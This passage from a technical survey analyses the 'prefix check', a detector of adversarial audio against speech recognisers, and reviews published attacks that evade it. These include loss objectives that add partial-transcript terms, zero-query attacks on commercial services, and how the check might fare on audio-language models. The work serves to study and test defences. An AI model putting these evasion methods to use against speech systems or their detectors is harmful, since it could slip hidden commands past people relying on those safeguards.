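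However, the transcript of the left-hand clip lacks the last letter of the target even when the recogniser receives the whole clip. At α = 0.1, transcripts of whole clips had on average 2.5 wrong characters out of 27, compared with 1.1 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. A device that requires an exact phrase might ignore some of these clips. At α = 0.3, character errors were no more frequent than with the older attack, but Liu and Ditzler give no AUC for that setting.

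Liu and Ditzler also report a louder perturbation, at −30 dB against −45 dB for the older attack, which means a peak more than five times as high. The −45 dB baseline is surprising because it was the quiet end of the range that Carlini and Wagner reported, and their average was −31 dB. If Liu and Ditzler measured −45 dB on new clips, evading the check required a much louder perturbation. If they took the figure from the published range, the real increase may have been close to 1 dB.

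Liu and Ditzler also quote their baseline AUC values for detection from the 2018 paper, although they made their own clips with Carlini and Wagner's attack and computed the clips' error rates under the check. The borrowed baseline matters less here than in the test on Wav2letter+, because the recordings and the type of network are largely the same. Of the three attacks, theirs gives the best evidence that a change in the attack, and not just in the recogniser, can weaken the check without any scoring of partial transcripts.

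### Three meanings of temporal dependency

The 2018 check in effect measures temporal dependency by the agreement between two transcripts. That agreement depends on the recogniser as well as the clip, so the same file could pass on one recogniser and fail on another.

Zhang and colleagues measure temporal dependency as the cross-correlation between the altered clip and the original. It was between 0.916 and 0.926 for three clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and between 0.990 and 0.999 for three made with their own. Cross-correlation measures how closely one waveform follows another, not how the early part of a recording relates to the later part. Random static correlates perfectly with an exact copy of itself, even though no moment of the static depends on any other.

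Their correlation coefficient mostly measures how much noise was added. If the noise is unrelated to the speech, the correlation is 1 / √(1 + N/S), where N and S are the average power of the noise and the speech. A value of 0.916 then corresponds to noise with 19% of the speech's power, and 0.990 to noise with 2%. A defender could not use this measure because it requires the unaltered recording.

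Liu and Ditzler use "temporal dependency" to mean the influence that hidden states from other frames have on the recogniser's output, which is a property of the network as it processes a clip. This meaning is the closest to what the check disturbs, because removing later sound changes those states.

Zhang and colleagues tried to preserve temporal dependency, Liu and Ditzler tried to suppress it, and Abdullah and colleagues tried to distort it as much as possible. All three groups reported that the check did poorly against their attacks. If "temporal dependency" meant a single property that the check detects, the check should have easily caught at least one of these attacks. Their success makes more sense if the check responds only to disagreement between two transcripts, which an attacker can avoid in several ways.

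### A lost property of speech, or a fragile perturbation

Yang and colleagues attributed the early scores to the perturbation destroying temporal information. Another explanation is that Carlini and Wagner's search tunes the perturbation to one exact input, so almost any change to the clip, including a cut, disrupts the target transcription.

The 2018 results already favoured the second explanation. In the tests of image-style defences on LibriSpeech, replacing each sample with the median of seven neighbours reduced the WER of adversarial clips, measured against the speaker's true words, from 103% to 35%. The WER of benign clips rose only from 3.1% to 3.6%. Seven samples last less than half a millisecond, so the smoothing removed much of the attack's effect without changing the order or timing of the words.

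The transcripts that Liu and Ditzler printed also suggest that the check was not measuring how much temporal structure the perturbation had destroyed. If it were, a small cut to the clip should have mattered less than a large one. But when the recogniser received 95% of Carlini and Wagner's clip, its output began "the i an edvery", which is further from the target than its output at 75%. The missing 5% lasted less than a quarter of a second.

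Dörr, Markert and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Resistant Audio Adversarial Examples*, traced one form of this fragility to the way recognisers divide sound into frames. They took four clips made with Carlini and Wagner's attack and added up to 800 samples of silence (less than 0.05 seconds) to the start, which shifted the original audio without otherwise changing it. The resulting transcripts differed by up to 30 character edits from target phrases of 22 to 51 characters.

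DeepSpeech starts a new frame every 320 samples. Adding 160 samples of silence to the start of a clip changes which part of the clip falls in each frame, and so changes the network's input. Adding 320 or 640 samples preserves the original division. The attack's search had always used that division, so it found a perturbation that worked with it but failed with most others.

To fix this, Dörr and colleagues added silence around the clip at every step of the search, with 320 − R samples before it and R after it, drawing a new random R from 1 to 320 each time. On average, 1,000 steps cover 306 of the 320 possible shifts. Three of the four new clips were then transcribed as their target phrase at every shift tested, and the fourth transcription was never off by more than one character. The fragility therefore came from how the attacker searched and was not inherent in adversarial audio.

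The experiment by Dörr and colleagues supports the second explanation by analogy, since it shows the same attack overfitting to a detail that the attacker had no reason to care about. It does not directly explain why the prefix check worked, because removing the end of a clip leaves the start of every remaining frame where it was and so never triggers the fault they found. They also did not run the check on their clips.

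A clip that is robust to one disturbance may also not be robust to another. When Dörr and colleagues played their improved clips through a loudspeaker, the transcripts were closer to the target than those of the old clips in all four cases, but still about 18 to 30 edits away. By contrast, clips that another group had optimised to survive simulated room echoes also worked fairly well under shifts that the optimisation had not included. So a clip made with random silence might or might not pass the prefix check.

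Liu and Ditzler's account lies between the two explanations. They argue that an ordinary attack shapes the output without adjusting the hidden states to match, so a cut that changes those states also disrupts the output. This explains how a missing quarter of a second can affect the first word. They add that benign speech survives because its temporal dependency stays intact. A simpler reason is that the recogniser was trained on speech, so each sound gives strong evidence for its letters. A small change in the hidden states seldom outweighs that evidence, whereas Carlini and Wagner's clips have much less margin for such a change.

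On this view, the check works only if the target phrase has little margin and the recogniser lets later sound influence earlier letters. Tramèr and colleagues removed the first condition at the cuts they prepared for, and Liu and Ditzler weakened the second. In the convolutional network in Zhang and colleagues' test, later sound may already have had little influence on earlier letters. The attack by Abdullah and colleagues had no target phrase for the check to disrupt.

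This combination fits the evidence better than the idea that adversarial audio loses a property of speech, but it does not explain the jump at k = 2/3 on Wav2letter+, and none of these groups tested it. A direct test would be to run Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech with and without its backward layer and apply the same check to both versions. If the explanation is right, the AUC should be clearly lower without the layer.

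Liu and Ditzler point to a second test, removing the beginning of the clip instead of the end. This would disturb the forward states, which both versions of DeepSpeech have. It would also shift the frames unless the cut removed a multiple of 320 samples, and that shift should make clips from the original attack fail for the reason Dörr and colleagues found.

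## The check since 2021: baseline, variants and newer speech models

Researchers who cited the prefix check after 2020 disagreed about whether it still worked. In 2021, *WaveGuard* described it as ineffective, citing the attack by Tramèr and colleagues, and called the informed attacks of 2018 incomplete. That same year, Zheng, Jiang and colleagues wrote in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* that "theoretically it can identify almost all audio AEs" (adversarial examples) aimed at speech recognisers. Later papers used the check as a baseline for new detectors, or as one of several defences for testing a new attack. They cover many more recognisers than the 2018 tests, but none designed an attack against the check.

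### Altering the clip instead of cutting it

The defence in *WaveGuard* works like the prefix check, but it alters the clip instead of cutting it and compares full transcripts. It flags a clip x if the CER between the transcripts of x and an altered copy g(x) exceeds a threshold.

The paper tests rounding, down-sampling and a filter that weakens very low and very high frequencies. It also tests two methods that rebuild the speech from a compact description. One uses a mel spectrogram, which records roughly how strong each frequency band is over time. The other uses linear predictive coding, which describes the sound with a simple model of the vocal tract.

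All five methods detected Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack on DeepSpeech almost perfectly. The tests used the 100 Common Voice clips from Carlini and Wagner's experiments, and Yang and colleagues drew their recordings from the same set. The prefix check's best AUC on that set was 0.936, while rounding reached 0.99. The two groups may have used different versions of DeepSpeech, but the gap suggests that the prefix check is one of the less effective ways to detect this attack.

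The proposers then attacked their own defence by minimising

CTC(x + δ, t) + CTC(g(x + δ), t)

under a bound on the size of δ. Their loop tightened the bound only when both transcripts matched the target phrase exactly. This is essentially the combination attack of 2018 with g in place of the cut, again with equal weights for the two losses. The last column shows how much louder the perturbation became than in an attack on the undefended recogniser, where it averaged −45.3 dB:

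| Alteration | AUC, ordinary attack | AUC, informed attack | Extra distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | 1.2 dB |
| Rounding to 6 bits | 0.99 | 0.11 | 8.6 dB |
| Down-sampling | 1.00 | 0.31 | 12.6 dB |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.21 | 28.6 dB |
| Mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.48 | 30.2 dB |

Attackers in 2020 needed about 1 dB more distortion to evade the prefix check, so it ranks with filtering among the weakest defenses in this table. Evading a defense that rebuilds the speech took far more distortion, and the resulting noise was plainly audible. But the proposers ran these attacks themselves, and a better search might need less distortion.

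The −45.3 dB figure, from the same collection, also makes it more likely that Liu and Ditzler measured their −45 dB baseline instead of copying it from Carlini and Wagner's published range. If so, steering the recogniser's hidden states made the perturbation about 15 dB louder, a much larger increase than scoring the partial transcripts directly caused.

### Seven recognisers in four languages

*DistriBlock* (Pizarro, Kolossa and Fischer, 2023) contains the broadest new test of the prefix check, which it uses as a baseline for its own detector. That detector looks for signs of uncertainty in the probabilities that a recogniser assigns to possible outputs at each step.

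They tested three recogniser designs. One joins wav2vec 2.0, an audio network pre-trained on unlabelled speech, to a CTC output. The other two are encoder-decoder recognisers, in which an encoder turns the audio into a sequence of vectors and a decoder generates the text piece by piece from these vectors. One has an LSTM decoder, and the other is a transformer, which uses attention throughout. For each recogniser, they compared 100 benign clips of at most five seconds with 100 adversarial versions.

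The check's average AUC was 0.953 against Carlini and Wagner's attack, slightly above the 2018 scores. It was 0.959 against an attack that also hides its noise beneath louder speech sounds, and 0.933 when the benign recordings contained background noise. The early result was therefore not limited to DeepSpeech or English.

| Recogniser | AUC, Carlini and Wagner | AUC, deleted frequencies | Targeted attacks missed | Clean benign clips flagged |
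|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM decoder, Italian | 0.856 | 0.733 | 9% | 36% |
| LSTM decoder, English | 0.970 | 0.755 | 1% | 34% |
| LSTM decoder with language model, English | 0.910 | 0.737 | 6% | 30% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC, Mandarin | 0.994 | 0.854 | 0% | 5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 with CTC, German | 0.984 | 0.788 | 0% | 4% |
| Transformer, Mandarin | 0.983 | 0.896 | 1% | 36% |
| Transformer, English | 0.977 | 0.716 | 4% | 4% |

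The last two columns depend on how one reads the paper's error counts. For the Italian recogniser, the paper reports 64 "true positives" for each attack. That makes sense only if a true positive is a benign clip that the check accepted, because the benign clips and the threshold stay the same while the attacks change. The paper's "false positive rate" is then the share of attacks that the check missed, and the other 36 benign clips are false alarms.

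On this reading, Pizarro and colleagues provide the false-alarm rates that the 2018 paper lacked. They chose thresholds using clips separate from the test set, aiming to miss at most 1% of attacks where possible. At those thresholds, the check missed about 3% of the targeted attacks in the test and flagged about 21% of clean benign speech. At these rates, if one clip in 1,000 were adversarial, about one alarm in 200 would come from an attack.

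The check flagged 36% of benign clips on the Mandarin transformer and 4% on the German recogniser, although the two have nearly the same AUC. Noise also raised the false alarm rate on the English transformer, from 4% for clean speech to 18% for noisy speech.

The check did worse against attacks meant only to make the transcript wrong. Its average AUC was 0.74 against a gradient attack and 0.55 against a genetic attack, which changed relatively little of the text. It averaged 0.78 against Abdullah and colleagues' attack, which deletes weak frequencies. They had measured 0.527 on Google's service.

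The new score comes from recognisers on which the check catches other attacks, and it suggests that cutting badly degraded speech often changes the early part of the transcript. However, Pizarro and colleagues used the harshest of the three settings they tried, so the difference from the Google result could come from the recogniser or from how badly the speech was degraded.

The high scores are consistent with the explanation that the check depends on later sound affecting earlier text, since all seven recognisers allow this. But the comparison doesn't test that explanation, because it includes no recogniser that transcribes without using later sound.

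They also don't show how well the check would work against an attacker who knows about it. Pizarro and colleagues mention that Zhang and colleagues had evaded the check, but they did not include that attack among the five in their comparison. They designed their adaptive attack to defeat their own detector.

### Attacks on commercial speech services

Zheng and colleagues tested the check against two attacks on commercial systems. The first, Occam, repeatedly queries an online speech service and needs only its final answer, not its probabilities. In the second, NI-Occam, the attacker prepares a clip without querying the target and then plays it to a voice assistant. NI-Occam worked for 52% of commands on average across five assistants, including Siri and Amazon Echo.

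The test compared 40 adversarial clips with 40 natural recordings of commands for each attack. It used a random cut between 0.2 and 0.8 for each clip and measured disagreement by WER. The AUC was 1.00 for Occam and 0.68 for NI-Occam, though with so few clips the 95% interval for NI-Occam is about 0.56 to 0.80. If the adversarial clips began as music, the perfect score for Occam may partly reflect differences between music and speech.

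Neither attack was designed with the check in mind. Zheng and colleagues attribute the difference to the location of the perturbation. NI-Occam usually concentrates it in a small piece of the clip, so a cut often leaves that piece intact or removes all of it. Either way, the transcript up to the cut can stay the same.

*Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) presents a stronger attack of this kind. The attacker starts with a quiet recording of the target command, mixes it into a song, and adjusts the mixture until several open-source recognisers transcribe the command. The attacker then sends the finished clip to a commercial service they have never queried.

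The paper tests the resulting clips against the prefix check at cuts of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on services from Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI. All ten commands evaded the check at every cut on every service. The attack's objective contains no partial transcripts, so the attack is not adaptive in the usual sense.

The starting point probably explains much of this success. The clip contains a faint version of real speech, which gives the recogniser evidence for each word near where it occurs. The attacker also needs one perturbation to work on several recognisers, so the perturbation cannot depend heavily on any one recogniser's internal states. The same clips passed the defence by Zeng and colleagues, which compares transcripts from different recognisers.

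But the result is less precise than an AUC. The paper counts a command as successful if at least one adversarial clip for it works. The counts also do not show how many benign clips the same threshold would flag. The commands have only two to four words, so a cut at 0.2 may leave no text to compare.

Listeners could also notice the attack. In a study of 38 people, they reported background speech in 46% of the trials with headphones and recognised 23% of the commands after a second listen. Through a loudspeaker, they recognised only 4% of the commands.

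### Variants of the check

Tramèr and colleagues pose an exercise about a variant that compares the transcript of the whole clip with the joined transcripts of its two halves. This variant is stricter than the prefix check because the second half must also produce the right text without the sound before it. But it shares the known weakness of the earlier two-part check, that an attacker can put the entire command in one half.

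An informed attacker could extend the 2020 objective with a third loss:

CTC(x', t) + CTC(x'₁, t₁) + CTC(x'₂, t₂)

Here x'₁ and x'₂ are the two halves of the altered clip x'. The attacker would choose t₁ as in the 2020 attack and use the rest of the target phrase as t₂. Each step would process twice as much audio as in the ordinary attack. No published work measures how much louder the perturbation would have to be, but one that works should exist, since clear speech with a pause at the cut passes the check easily.

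The variant would also affect benign speech, because a word broken at the cut can now cause an error on each side of it. The defender would therefore need a more tolerant threshold.

Other detectors divide the clip differently. *Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Zong, Chow and colleagues, 2022) lists the prefix check beside MultiPAD, a partition-based detector for DeepSpeech from 2020. Using more cuts should make a detector harder to evade, but the 2020 attack already produced consistent transcripts at three cuts at once. If a detector removed the beginning of a clip, as Liu and Ditzler suggested, an attacker would have to change the attack's objective in a similar way.

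A defender could also shift the clip by a fraction of a frame and compare the transcripts. This should catch Carlini and Wagner's original clips, but probably not the ones that Dörr and colleagues built to survive such shifts. Those clips amount to an adaptive attack on this variant.

Combining signals is more promising but easy to test badly. When Pizarro and colleagues attacked their own detector with full knowledge of it, its average accuracy fell to between 45% and 61%, depending on the version. Guessing would give 50%. Because the new clips were much noisier, the researchers added a second test that filters the audio and compares the transcripts before and after. With this test, average accuracy recovered to between 88% and 97%.

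However, the attacker had not prepared for the filter. A full test would add the loss on the filtered clip to the attacker's objective, as the informed attacks in *WaveGuard* do. Any detector that combined a prefix check with other signals would need the same kind of test.

### What newer models change

Among newer recogniser designs, encoder-decoder models have the most evidence about how well the check works. Results from Pizarro and colleagues show that it works on these models against attackers who don't try to evade it. However, the zero-query attack evades it on OpenAI's service, which ran a version of Whisper at the time.

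These recognisers may also produce more false alarms. The decoder predicts each word partly from its earlier output, so one different word at the start can change the words that follow. It may also complete a sentence that was cut off partway. Four of the five encoder-decoder recognisers in the table flagged at least 30% of benign clips, compared with 4% and 5% for the two CTC recognisers. This pattern is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it, because the languages, training data and thresholds also differ.

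The check can never flag an adversarial clip when a streaming recogniser uses no later sound and decodes with greedy CTC. Such a network gives each frame before the cut the same probabilities whether it processes the first part alone or the whole clip. Greedy CTC merges repeats and deletes blanks from left to right, so the transcript of the first part always exactly matches the start of the whole transcript.

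Real streaming systems often wait for a little more audio before transcribing a word, and some revise recent words as more speech arrives. Their interim transcripts would give a defender the partial text without running the recognizer a second time. But ordinary speech also causes revisions, so a defender would have to show that adversarial clips cause more of them, or cause revisions further back in the transcript. This argument is based on how the systems are designed, and measurements could show that some of them revise adversarial text in a distinctive way.

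The check may have nothing to compare in audio-language models, which take sound as input and write a reply. The right answer to "What is the capital of France?" is "Paris". If the recording stops after "What is the capital", a sensible reply might be "Which country do you mean?" The two replies have no words in common, although the recording is benign. Comparing their meanings instead of their letters would not solve this, because the missing words changed the question.

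Speaker identification, which outputs a person's identity instead of text, is a simpler case of the same difficulty. Zheng and colleagues split adversarial clips for Microsoft's speaker identification service at random points, and the attack still succeeded 80% of the time. The impostor's voice can be present throughout the clip, so each part can yield the same wrong name.

A search of arXiv for work since June 2025 on adversarial audio against speech recognisers or audio-language models found no paper that compares a model's output for part of a clip with its output for the whole. A defender could ask an audio-language model to transcribe the recording before answering it, then run the prefix check on the transcripts. But an attacker who wants a particular answer does not need to change the transcript. If the perturbation affects only the reply, both transcripts could be accurate, and the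 check would accept the clip.
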